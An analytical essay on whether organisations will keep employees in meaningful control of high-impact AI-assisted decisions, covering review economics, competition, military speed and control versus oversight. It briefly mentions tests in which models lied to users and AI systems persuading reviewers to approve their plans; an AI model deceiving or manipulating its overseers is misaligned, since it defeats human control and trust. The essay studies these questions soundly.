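# Will large organisations demand AI tools that keep their employees in control of high-impact decisions?

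## The claim and what would count as human control

Companies, government departments and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen job applicants, check benefit claims, read medical scans and propose military targets. Many of these uses involve high-impact decisions, meaning those with serious effects on life, liberty, livelihood, large sums of money or an organisation's survival. Some writers expect organisations to insist on tools that keep their own employees in control of such decisions, because the organisations suffer the consequences of bad ones, such as lawsuits, financial losses or deaths. Others expect competition, cost and the need for speed to remove people from these decisions, or to leave them approving whatever the AI produces.

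Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made the pessimistic case in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in Science in May 2024). They warned that as AI systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries "might be forced" to cut back on expensive human checking or lose to rivals. The journalist Timothy B. Lee quoted this warning in his 2025 Understanding AI article, *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, and replied that sensible organisations can keep both the checks and the benefits, much as they do when they delegate work to people.

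The dispute is hard to settle because "human control" can describe anything from a doctor who rereads a scan to a clerk who clicks "accept" four hundred times a day.

### Meaningful and nominal control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and by 2014 it had become a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It still has no agreed definition. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later grounded the idea in the theory of moral responsibility. They require that the process leading to an act respond to reasons for and against it, and that the person own that process. That may be a good account of who deserves blame, but a purchasing officer could not test a product against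 it.

In more practical terms, a person has meaningful control of a decision when they have the information, time, competence and authority to change or stop it, and the outcome depends on what they decide. Control is nominal when the person formally approves the decision but one or more of these conditions is not met.

Information means anything that would reveal a mistake by the system, including the underlying evidence, the system's confidence, and signs that this case differs from the cases it learned from. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat monitoring as a problem of signal detection. The reviewer gathers cues until they justify stepping in, and does worse when the system hides the cues, delivers them late or scatters them over several screens. The reviewer also needs enough time to read those cues and act on them. Competence includes knowing the subject,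 knowing how the tool tends to fail, and having some defence against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

People can have formal authority over a decision without being able to exercise it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers had the formal power to override it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the European Union's own institutions, describes the obstacles they faced in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The display also made it hard to judge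 whether a classification fitted the job seeker, so none of the four conditions was met.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) gives a different list of conditions: causal power, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues leave out competence because they see it as knowing what to do and being able to do it, which their other conditions largely cover. Competence is still worth keeping separate in a study of purchasing, because a buyer gets it by hiring and training, but gets information mostly through the design of the tool.

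Their condition about intentions is harder to set aside. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many passed them through without proper review. EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions because staff could have stopped bad notices but had motives not to. It seems at least as accurate to say they lacked useful authority, because using it would have counted against them.

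Testing whether the outcome depends on the person rules out arrangements that only look like human control. Sterz and colleagues write of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a process in which nobody acts on what the reviewer enters. Liu and Xu write that when a physician disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion, the system must allow the correction and the corrected result must take effect. People may notice when they lack a real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than participants who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

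A reviewer who approves every recommendation may still control the decisions, provided that the recommendations were good and the reviewer would have refused a bad one. A high approval rate therefore proves little by itself. Reviewers' responses to planted errors are better evidence. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests inserting simulated anomalies into operators' work at regular intervals, where this harms nobody, and recording how accurately and how fast they respond.

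The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, uses a similar test. It asks whether a person can influence a decision before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it", or simply applies the system's output. A summary of the regulator's draft guidance by the law firm Burges Salmon lists training and attention to the relevant data as further requirements. According to the summary, the review must happen while the decision can still change, but the summary doesn't specify how long the reviewer should have, which can matter a great deal.

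### One approval, two ways

In an invented example, an AI system gives an officer a list of 120 proposed targets, and no strike goes ahead without the officer's approval.

| Condition | Ten seconds per entry, no sources | Evidence, time and a right to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A name, a location and a score | The images, intercepts and reports behind each entry, with their dates and gaps |
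| Time | 20 minutes for the list | 20 minutes for each entry, 40 hours for the list |
| Competence | Trained in targeting, with nothing to apply the training to | The same training, now usable |
| Authority | A "reject" button, and a commander who wants the list back within the half hour | A rejection removes the entry and does not count against the officer |

In the version with ten seconds per entry, the officer could still spare the target by pressing "reject". But the officer's control is only nominal, because mistaken and correct entries look the same on the screen, so a rejection would be a guess rather than a judgement.

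Employees have meaningful control if they have the evidence, the time and the right to reject an entry, and if their rejections stand. If a rejected entry reappears on a colleague's list the next morning, control is nominal again, and nobody would learn this from the written procedure.

The careful version also takes 120 times as much of the officer's working time. An organisation that says it wants human control has to accept roughly that much extra work, give its reviewers fewer cases, or find a quicker way to meet the same conditions.

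### The loop, and the difference between control and oversight

Engineers and lawyers often describe a person's place in an automated process in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody watches it act, though somebody may look at the results later.

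These labels describe a person's position relative to the system, and the four conditions may or may not hold in that position. The officer who has only ten seconds per entry is still in the loop. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, observe that some organisations include a person only as a formality, in a system that was never designed to take that person's judgement into account. For a person on the loop, harm may also occur before they understand what is happening.

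Speed matters most with AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that work at superhuman speed and scale and interact with one another. It adds that supervision costs money and weakens the main reason for buying an agent, which is that it works alone. People can also quickly stop checking an agent's actions without anyone ordering it, as Lee found when he tested Claude Code, a programming agent that asked permission before it ran potentially harmful commands. He reports in Understanding AI that he often did not understand what the agent was trying to do, grew tired of approving commands, and gave it blanket permission for many common ones.

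A limit fixed beforehand still protected him: the agent could reach only the files in its working directory. Manheim and Homewood count such a limit as control, even though no person acts at each step. They use "control" for operational measures that someone sets up before the system runs, or applies while it runs, to prevent a failure. They use "oversight" for policy and governance work and for review after the event, where the aim is usually to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid the next one. Audits, appeals, accident reports and liability are all forms of oversight. A human on the loop exercises oversight by watching the system and control by stepping in. Oversight that is meant to prevent harm always needs some control behind it, because an alarm doesn't prevent harm if nobody can stop the machine.

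Oversight may be enough where an organisation can easily undo its mistakes. A bank, for example, can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment it discovers the next day. But nobody can reverse a military strike, and a wrongly dismissed employee who wins an appeal a year later has still lost the year. If an organisation offers audits and appeals for such decisions but nobody can intervene beforehand, it has oversight but not human control.

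Gaube and colleagues and EDPS count real-time intervention as oversight, whereas Manheim and Homewood call it control. A rule that requires "human oversight" may therefore demand real-time control or only a review afterwards. The distinction can also depend on how a system is described. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human inspector at the end. Management can describe it as an automated process under outside oversight or as a single system with a human in the loop, even though the inspector does the same work.

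### Levels of decision

It also matters which decision the person controls. At the strategic level, people choose aims and commit resources, as when a government decides whether to go to war or a company decides whether to close a division. At the operational level, they plan and coordinate the work towards those aims, including which units or suppliers to use and in what order. At the tactical level, they take individual actions, such as ordering a military strike, approving a loan or dismissing an employee.

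Different conditions are hard to meet at different levels of an organisation. Time tends to be scarcest at the tactical level, where a system can produce cases faster than anyone can read them. A board or a general staff usually has days or weeks, but it relies on summaries. If a decision-support tool (a system that analyses, ranks or recommends and leaves the formal decision to a person) selects the facts and orders the options, adequate information becomes the hardest condition to meet. EDPS notes more generally that the output of such a tool reflects a series of intermediate steps, including a judgement about which data are relevant, that take place before a person sees anything.

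Control at one level of decision does not extend to the level below. A commander who sets the criteria for a target list makes an operational decision, but if nobody then examines the entries, the system makes the tactical decisions.

### Whose control a buyer is buying

"Control" is also ambiguous in procurement, the process by which an organisation specifies, selects, contracts for and tests what it buys. A buyer who asks for control of an AI tool may want to be free of restrictions the vendor imposes by contract or through the model's design. The buyer's leaders may want more control over their own organisation, through a tool that applies head office's policy uniformly and reports anyone who departs from it. Or the buyer may want individual employees to be able to judge a case and refuse.

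A tool can increase one of these and reduce another. If an agency persuades a vendor to drop a ban on fully automated decisions, the agency gains freedom, but its caseworkers lose a guarantee that one of them will decide. A dashboard that logs every override and sends the totals to headquarters lets leaders see more, but caseworkers may learn that they will be questioned about overrides, as some Polish advisers did even without a dashboard. The same log can also protect meaningful control, depending largely on who reads it and what they do with it. EDPS recommends recording and analysing every override, and giving operators the power to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal.

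The claim is that organisations will demand AI tools that preserve employees' power to judge and refuse. Evidence that buyers dislike vendors' limits, or that executives want tighter command, does not support this claim and in some cases will count against it.

### Stated, written and sustained demand

Buyers can express demand for human control in survey answers, in rules and contracts, and in what they keep doing once the tool is in use. These three kinds of evidence carry different weight.

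A survey can show that managers regard human control as desirable, and perhaps which decisions worry them most. But respondents can agree that people should make the important decisions without giving anything up, and they may have any of the meanings above in mind. Surveys are therefore weak evidence of how much speed or money the same managers would give up for human control.

A written requirement is stronger evidence of demand, because a supplier or a court can hold the organisation to it. Its value depends on the wording. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each entry can still satisfy "A human shall approve each decision". The EDPS's checklist, which EU institutions can use to assess themselves, includes a maximum workload per shift, an explicit statement in the task description that the operator may override the system, and a second independent reviewer for high-stakes decisions.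 A supplier or an auditor can check terms like these when a buyer writes them into a contract or a staffing plan. If a legislature imposed the requirement, a compliant purchase shows that the law influences buyers, but not whether they would have wanted human control without it.

Only records of use can show whether employees keep control in practice. The useful ones show how long reviewers spend on each case, what happens to their overrides, whether they catch planted errors, and how people who refused were treated. These records rarely reveal motives, and a low override rate could mean either that the tool is excellent or that the reviewer is inattentive. But they can contradict what an organisation believes about itself. The legal news site Inside Privacy reports that when the British regulator looked at automated recruitment, many employers described their tools as support for human decision-makers,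 but the regulator's evidence suggested that humans often had no meaningful involvement.

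## Theory: when human review is worth its price

Lee expects organisations to keep people in charge of high-stakes decisions because that is largely how they make such decisions now. Someone writes a proposal, and other people review it before anyone carries it out. His examples in Understanding AI are the memos executives write before a product launch, the blueprints for a factory, and the proposal a medical scientist sends to funders and an ethics board before a clinical study. He thinks AI agents will draft many of these proposals and that reviewers will use AI to help evaluate them, but he expects the reviewers to insist on a document they can understand before anyone acts on it.

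This is a fair description of strategic decisions and much operational planning, but it fits tactical decisions less well. An insurer that decides ten thousand claims a week doesn't circulate a proposal for each one, although a refusal can be a high-impact decision for the claimant.

### What Lee's argument needs

Lee answers the warning about competition by pointing out that managers can face financial, professional and legal consequences for approving a bad decision, but don't get fired for holding too many meetings. Banks and health care providers could already work much faster if they cut back on review. They mostly don't, because the regulatory trouble and damage to their reputation from a serious mistake would outweigh the benefits of extra speed. Lee thinks AI agents may push some of these organisations to take more risks, but he finds it implausible that competition will force them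 to give up human review.

Lee gives a good reason to expect formal human approval, but a weaker reason to expect meaningful control. A manager who fears blame wants protection, and catching errors is only one way to get it. A signature, a completed checklist and detailed records may protect the manager even if the reviewer had no real chance of finding the fault.

A reader commenting at Understanding AI made a related objection. The reader wrote that people defer to experts all the time, and will defer to a system that their managers and its vendor keep calling superhuman. Lawyers, academics and journalists had already accepted false AI output without checking it. Lee replied that some of the lawyers got into serious trouble, which taught the profession to check, and that he expects similar trial and error elsewhere. The reader partly accepted this but pointed out that law and medicine have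 institutions that punish misuse, which many other fields lack. Lee's reply also assumes that mistakes come to light. An opposing lawyer has every reason to look up a citation and discover that the case doesn't exist, but a good applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool usually just goes away.

Lee also argues that review adds little delay, because carrying out a decision almost always happens at the speed of the physical world. An AI agent might draw up a factory blueprint in five minutes, but the factory would still take months or years to build. A week or even a month of review would hardly change the opening date and might improve the design.

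A reader replied that nobody wants a bodyguard to stop and double-check, especially when the attacker uses AI that acts without human intervention. Lee conceded that physical combat is one of the harder cases and that armed forces will hand some decisions to automated systems, with bad consequences. He can imagine an individual drone deciding when to fire on its assigned target, but he expects generals to keep deciding how many drones to send and what kinds of targets to attack. Letting a drone decide when to fire is a large concession, because firing on a person is about as high-impact as a decision can be. Some decisions outside combat are also fast. For example, a bank's order to freeze an account takes effect almost as soon as a computer records it.

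His last premise is that people hold context and values that the system lacks. A chief executive who sees the factory blueprint may realise that she left an important goal out of her instructions. Someone may remember that a certain part failed last time and cost the company $50,000. People tell one another such things without writing them down where a machine could read them. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb make a similar division in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, where they interpret recent AI as an improvement in prediction and use "judgment" for the separate work of deciding what each possible outcome would be worth. That work takes effort because someone has to think about each possible state of the world.

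This seems to me the most durable of Lee's premises, but it supports less than he takes from it.

Having to consult people does not by itself give them the power to stop a decision. A system could ask the chief executive about her aims and then make the decision itself. Companies can also record more of what their employees know. One reader expected that once AI matched people in most abilities, including social ones, organisations would prefer AI even for oversight.

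Another reader argued that human approval protects an organisation only if the system cannot persuade people to approve its plans. A long run of excellent plans could be persuasive enough, without any deception. Lee takes seriously the tests in which models lied to users after researchers gave them conflicting goals, but he considers deception manageable because organisations already guard against employees with hidden motives.

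Lee mentions only in his final paragraph that he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The reader who raised persuasion thought he should have said this at the start, because the argument depends on it. Lee answered that the two sides disagree about how much intelligence achieves compared with knowledge, relationships and physical resources. His argument is therefore best read as a claim about systems whose mistakes a competent reviewer can still recognise.

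### A rule for when review pays

Lee observes that a video game start-up may skip formal code review while a large hospital system may test an update for months, because each weighs the cost of review against the cost of a fault.

Suppose that an AI system's proposal contains a serious error with probability p, and that an uncorrected error costs the organisation L. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. If a reviewer corrects a serious error with probability q, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − q) × L, so review saves p × q × L. Against this, the organisation pays c for the reviewer's work and waits for a time d, and each unit of waiting costs v. Review pays when

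p × q × L > c + d × v

The value of q depends largely on whether the conditions for meaningful control are met. A reviewer who lacks evidence, time or the authority to change the outcome corrects almost no errors, so the saving is close to zero however large L is. The figures below are invented.

| Decision | p | q | L | Saving from review | Cost of review and delay | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
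| Factory plan | 0.05 | 0.4 | $50m | $1m | $190,000 | Yes |
| Insurance claim | 0.1 | 0.3 | $200 | $6 | $15 | No |
| Insurance claim with liability | 0.1 | 0.3 | $2,000 | $60 | $15 | Yes |
| Drone interception | 0.05 | 0.3 | $1m | $15,000 | $50,000 | No |
| Factory plan from a better AI system | 0.005 | 0.4 | $50m | $100,000 | $190,000 | No |

For the factory, review costs $90,000 in engineers' time plus two weeks' delay at $50,000 a week. It would still be worth the cost if it took two months. This is the kind of decision Lee has in mind, and in this case the calculation supports his view.

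Checking the insurance claim takes a member of staff a few minutes and costs $15. A wrong refusal may cost the customer thousands, but L counts only the insurer's own loss, which averages $200 because few customers complain. With L that low, the insurer has no financial reason to want human review. If courts or regulators make it pay for wrong refusals and L rises to $2,000, the check becomes worthwhile.

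In the drone case, an air defence system is about to fire at an approaching object, and a mistake would destroy a friendly drone worth $1m. A human check takes ten seconds. Each second adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance that a hostile drone destroys a $5m radar, an expected loss of $5,000 a second. Review does not pay unless L, the loss from a mistake, exceeds about $3.3m. Any plausible figure for an aircraft with people on board would be well above that, so the same armed force might sensibly require approval in airspace it shares with civilian traffic and drop the requirement elsewhere.

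The last row is the hardest to reconcile with Lee's argument. If a better system makes a tenth as many serious errors, reviewing the factory plan saves only $100,000, which is less than the review costs. With the other figures unchanged, review stops paying for itself when the error rate falls to just under 1%. It would become worthwhile again if the company used the better system for decisions with more than $95m at stake. Whether demand for review lasts therefore depends partly on whether organisations move to higher-stakes decisions as quickly as the systems improve.

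But buyers may not know p. An insurer can estimate it from thousands of past claims, but a company builds few factories, so it would have to rely on the vendor's tests or on experience with other kinds of decision. It might reasonably assume a higher error rate than the vendor advertises. This uncertainty favours human review of rare, large decisions. A company that could not survive a $50m loss would also be willing to pay more for protection than it would save on average.

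Reviewers can do harm too, by overturning correct proposals. If a reviewer rejects a sound proposal with probability f, and each such rejection costs M, the rule becomes

p × q × L > c + d × v + (1 − p) × f × M

Suppose the factory's reviewers reject one sound plan in ten, and each rejection wastes $1m on redesign. With the original system, this adds $95,000 to the cost of review, and review still easily pays for itself. With the better system it adds $99,500, nearly all of the $100,000 that review saves, before counting engineers' time or delays. As a system improves, almost all of its proposals are sound, so a reviewer has more chances to reject a good plan than to catch a bad one. Only experiments can supply realistic values for q and f.

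### Formal and real authority

The rule treats q as a fixed number, but reviewers choose how carefully to check. Economists have studied this choice in all-human organisations. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

In their model a principal, such as a chief executive, hires an agent, such as a division manager, to look for a project. The possible projects seem identical until someone investigates, and some would do real damage. The principal's preferred project earns her B. The agent's preferred project earns her only α × B on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, the agent with probability e, and each can raise that probability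 only by spending more effort. If the principal keeps formal authority, her expected return is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her effort

If the principal has learned the facts, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent has learned them, she accepts his recommendation, because overruling him blindly would probably leave her worse off. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. The agent then has real authority, although the principal could legally overrule him.

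Nominal control can therefore be a sensible choice, even for careful and well-motivated people. In the model, it is more likely when the principal has less to gain from investigating. A small increase in E is worth (1 − α × e) × B per unit to the principal. If α × e is 0.5, raising her chance of knowing the facts by one percentage point is worth 0.5% of B, but if α × e is 0.95, it is worth only 0.05% of B. The principal therefore investigates less when the agent is better informed and better aligned. Aghion and Tirole were writing about people, but if the agent is an AI system, the result is much the same as in the last row of the table.

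According to the forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan foresees chief executives deferring to AI systems on most or all of the big decisions in running a company. This would be an extreme case, in which executives keep all of their formal authority but little real authority.

Urgency and overload both reduce review. In the model, a principal whose product will soon be obsolete makes only a cursory check, or none if α is high enough. A principal with more subordinates has less attention for each. Aghion and Tirole find that some overload is still best for a firm, because subordinates work harder at finding good projects when they know their superior is too busy to overrule them often. An AI system presumably needs no such encouragement, so a manager who supervises thirty AI agents would lose control without gaining any initiative.

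The principal can sometimes do better than rubber-stamp the agent's proposal. If she knows that one of the promising projects would cause a loss, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled that project out. Lee's reviewers do something similar when they demand a proposal they can understand. But this works only with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the principal can verify once she receives it. If an AI system gives a fluent explanation that the reviewer cannot check, she learns only what the system recommends.

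Aghion and Tirole also argue that a principal is more likely to give away a decision altogether when it matters little to her or when she trusts the agent with it. This fits Lee's expectation that generals will keep the larger choices and leave individual shots to drones. But a decision that matters little to the head of an organisation can matter a great deal to someone outside it, as with the refused insurance claim. Liability can make such decisions matter more to the organisation, but Aghion and Tirole warn that heavy liability for integrated firms may lead them to split off activities that they would do better to keep. An insurer that had to pay $2,000 for each wrong refusal could likewise hand its claims to a contractor instead of hiring reviewers.

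*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adds AI to this line of work. In its model, a principal gives a decision either to a human agent or to an AI system. The AI system's choices are closer to what the principal wants. But she may also want the human agent to put effort into learning what the options are worth, and people make less effort if somebody or something else will decide. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes the danger as people falling "asleep at the wheel". When the principal wants that effort, she is more likely to let the human agent decide, to spend less on the AI system's reliability, and to accept a system that may be biased.

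An organisation might therefore want its employees to decide even if no court would hold it liable, because deciding keeps them attentive. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool errs in 5% of cases and an alert employee corrects 60% of the errors, which leaves errors in 2% of cases. If a better tool errs in 3% of cases but a bored employee corrects only 10% of the errors, 2.7% of cases still contain errors, so the worse tool gives the better result. But a tool that errs in only 1% of cases leaves fewer errors than either, even if nobody checks it. On these figures, the need to keep employees alert is a reason for human authority only while the tools are moderately good.

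### Control without approving every action

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), see a very limited role for human approval of each action. They argue that in most settings it removes so much of the benefit of automation that either the person becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. They agree with Bengio and Hinton on this point, but they expect people to remain in control by other means, including audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, circuit breakers that halt a system automatically, strict limits on access, and reversible actions. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI.

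Reversible actions and circuit breakers lower L, while monitoring directs review to the cases where it is most useful. Suppose the insurer without liability has 100 claims, ten of them wrongly decided, and a screening tool picks out ten claims that include five of the errors. For those ten, p is 0.5, so review saves 0.5 × 0.3 × $200 = $30 per claim and costs $15. Reviewing them is therefore worthwhile, even though reviewing all 100 would lose money. The insurer would have better oversight of its system, but its employees would control only a tenth of the decisions, and the other 90 claims, including five errors, would go through without any human decision.

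Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason companies keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They cite self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads on safety, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This shows that companies can suffer for unsafe products, but not that buyers want people to make the decisions, since self-driving cars are designed to drive without a human. As a counterexample, they note that social media companies arguably neglected safety and kept their customers, partly because it is very hard to trace a particular harm to a recommendation algorithm. Harm from decisions about jobs, loans and benefits may often be similarly hard to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explicitly excludes military AI.

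The main objection is that AI may not stay within the limits Narayanan and Kapoor assume. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will disprove most claims about what AI cannot do. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in human control depends partly on such claims. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, disputes both predictions. If the prediction about persuasion is wrong, q could fall for the most capable systems even with human reviewers still in place.

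Eric Drexler, writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argues for separating proposal, review and execution on grounds other than blame or liability. In his "open agency" model, people state a goal, several AI models generate competing plans, and other models criticise and compare them. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while independent monitors report on the results. Drexler thinks this suits work such as building a factory or developing a drug, which already requires people to coordinate many skills over time. He thinks merging planning, decision, execution and auditing into one opaque system would have drawbacks and simplify nothing. He makes an exception for narrow tasks that need fast decisions, such as driving.

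If Drexler is right, organisations would prefer tools with visible plans and natural stopping points simply because those tools work better, and employees could use the stopping points to intervene. However, he asserts the drawbacks of merging the roles without measuring them, and a single system that plans and acts may turn out to be cheaper. His arrangement also doesn't guarantee human control. Drexler acknowledges that capable AI models could in principle fill any or all of the roles, so a company could adopt the whole arrangement, including its rival plans, critics and budgets, without employing anyone to read the plans.

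## Theory: competition, speed and the interests of leaders

An organisation with no rivals could decide whether to review an AI system's work by comparing the cost of review with the cost of the errors it prevents. If it has rivals, it also has to consider that they might stop reviewing and become faster and cheaper. Review that would otherwise save the organisation money may then lose it money.

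Bengio and colleagues fear that this could happen widely. In their account, people under competitive pressure may hand influence to AI systems that haven't plotted to get it. Autonomous systems then gradually take on important roles in society, even if nobody wants humans to lose control. An organisation that cuts corners can also keep the gains and leave others to deal with the consequences.

### A game between two rivals

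Suppose two insurers each make $50m a year before subtracting the cost of review or of the errors it prevents. Review costs $10m in salaries and delay, and prevents errors that would cost $15m. If only one insurer drops review, it settles claims faster and charges less, so it takes business worth $12m in profit from its rival. The table shows each insurer's yearly profit in millions of dollars. All the figures are invented.

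| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A 40, B 40 | A 28, B 47 |
| **A drops review** | A 47, B 28 | A 35, B 35 |

Each insurer earns $40m if both keep review and $35m if both drop it. But each earns $7m more by dropping review, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop it, and each ends up $5m worse off than if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

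If C is the cost of review, R the losses it prevents and S the profit that moves to an insurer that drops review alone, the dilemma arises when

C < R < C + S

Review isn't worth having, even without a rival, if R is less than C, but an insurer keeps it whatever its rival does if R is greater than C + S. Lee's argument that banks and health care providers won't abandon review implies that R is very large for them. Bengio and colleagues expect AI to become faster and cheaper than people, which would raise both the relative cost of waiting for a reviewer and the business an organisation loses by waiting. The disagreement is therefore largely about how large R, C and S are, and the answer could differ between industries.

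The insurers can't solve the problem by promising each other to keep review, because each would still gain by breaking the promise. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches this result in a model of companies that replace workers with AI. Each company saves on wages, but the lost jobs reduce demand for everyone's products, and a company bears only its own share of that loss. In the simplest version, if replacing one worker saves a company $30,000 and reduces the companies' total sales by $100,000, each of three companies would bear about $33,000 of the loss. That is more than the saving, so none automates. With four companies, each bears only $25,000, so all of them automate, even if they know they would make more money by all holding back.

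That model concerns jobs in general, not reviewers, but public distrust could work in a similar way. If one insurer's wrongful refusals make people suspicious of all insurers, the careless insurer bears only part of the damage, and its share is smaller in an industry with more companies.

### What breaks the game and what tightens it

A regulator could end the insurers' dilemma by fining any insurer more than $7m for dropping review. Courts could do the same by making insurers pay more for wrong decisions, which would raise R from $15m to above $22m. Bengio and colleagues favour binding standards and legal liability. They also want developers of the most capable systems to produce safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks stay within limits set by government. Under their proposals, some requirements would take effect automatically once AI reached a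 given level of capability, and governments would be ready to restrict AI's autonomy in key social roles. Most of these measures target AI developers, so they would affect an insurer's claims department only indirectly.

Slow execution, as in Lee's factory example, also helps companies keep review, because a short review then drives few customers away. In the insurance example, both companies keep review if less than $5m in profit would move to a company that dropped it.

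Customers who can see the difference might leave a company that drops human review. A patient may choose a hospital because a doctor there reads every scan. Someone buying insurance has much less chance to judge how carefully the company would handle a claim, because they may never make one.

Rivals that compete year after year may also deter each other from dropping review. Suppose each insurer will drop review for good if the other does. The first to drop it gains $7m that year but loses $5m in every later year. An insurer does better to keep review if it values each year's profit at more than about 58% of the same profit a year earlier. The threat of retaliation works only if both insurers expect the rivalry to last and each can see whether the other still reviews its decisions.

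That is hard to observe, because an insurer can keep the approval step but cut the time allowed for it. Customers and regulators still see a human approver, while the insurer gets most of the savings. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this can happen without anyone planning it. When AI agents produce work faster than people can review it, reviewers trust it too much, start approving repeated requests by reflex, and may eventually lose the skills they need to judge it. These weaknesses can exist long before a visible failure. Competition may therefore leave employees with only nominal control more often than it removes them from the process, and buyers could keep asking for a human in the loop while this happens.

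The pressure to drop human approval is stronger in war, because a side that waits for it may lose and no court can fine a side that skips it. Each side would also struggle to verify that the other's weapons still need human approval, since a software update could remove the requirement overnight. A 2025 strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warns that competition between states could make them tolerate a high risk of losing control of AI. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a post about the paper on the blog thezvi, argues that companies have the same motive.

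Financial trading and cyber defence also leave little time for human approval. In some kinds of trading, a company that takes ten seconds to approve an order will lose the price to someone else. An intruder in a computer network may copy files while the defenders wait for a manager to approve a response. But organisations can set limits on such systems beforehand. A trading company can cap the total amount its software may put at risk, and a hospital can let security software disconnect one laptop but require approval to shut down the whole network.

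Companies that sell AI may also face a dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI models on game-theory scenarios, includes one in which business clients ask two dominant AI platforms whether they will support full automation of staff or insist on keeping humans in the loop. If one platform protects human jobs while the other automates fully, the cautious platform has higher costs and loses clients. The scenario is a test question, so it isn't evidence of how real companies behave, and it assumes that clients will choose the cheaper, fully automated service. If organisations demand human control, as Lee expects, a platform that offers it could gain clients.

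### Speed and the levels of decision

Lee would handle the problem of speed by letting drones decide when to fire while generals keep the larger choices. In his replies to readers of Understanding AI, he compares such a drone to a Waymo car that makes its own second-by-second driving decisions. He calls the generals' choices strategic, but most of them, such as which part of the battlefield to send the drones to, are operational, because they coordinate forces towards an aim that somebody has already chosen.

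Speed puts pressure on operational decisions as well as tactical ones. At the tactical level, a ten-second check lengthens a five-second interception to fifteen seconds, and the missile may arrive first. At the strategic level, ten extra days of discussion add about 5% to a six-month campaign. Operational planning falls between the two. Suppose a headquarters issues one plan a day and spends four hours reviewing it. If its automated units and the enemy's can both carry out a day's plan in an hour, the plan is out of date before the review ends. The headquarters can then review less carefully, or write more general plans that leave more to the machines.

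People could also lose control of a strategic outcome without giving up any strategic decision. For example, two states might patrol a disputed border with drones that are allowed to return fire without approval. If the chance that a drone mistakes a harmless movement for an attack and fires is one in a thousand per encounter, the chance of at least one such mistake over 1,000 independent encounters is about 63%. If the drones then exchange fire every 30 seconds, they can do so 240 times during a two-hour meeting of ministers.

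The ministers still have the formal authority to decide whether to go to war, but by the end of the meeting, keeping the peace means accepting serious losses and trusting an enemy whose drones are still firing. Human soldiers also start unwanted fights, but with automated forces the fighting could spread faster, and a fault in shared software could cause the same mistake in many places at once.

The same thing can happen in business. An AI agent might approve 10,000 property loans that each satisfy the bank's rules but together leave most of the bank's capital dependent on house prices in one city. The board might discover this only afterwards, even though nobody at the bank decided to take that risk.

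Leaders can reduce this danger by limiting the combined effect of tactical decisions. The bank can cap its loans in one city, and a government can restrict where its drones fly and require them to withdraw after a set number of shots. Lee's division of labour is plausible if such limits hold. But a commander has the strongest reason to lift them during a heavy attack, when withdrawing could lose the battle, even though continuing could start a larger war.

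AI can also influence strategic decisions by narrowing the options leaders see. Suppose a government wants to regain a town, and its planning tool compares 20 plans and shows the commander the three that would capture it fastest. The commander can study these for a week and reject any of them, but won't see slower options such as a blockade or a negotiated withdrawal, because whoever chose the tool's ranking rule decided that speed matters most.

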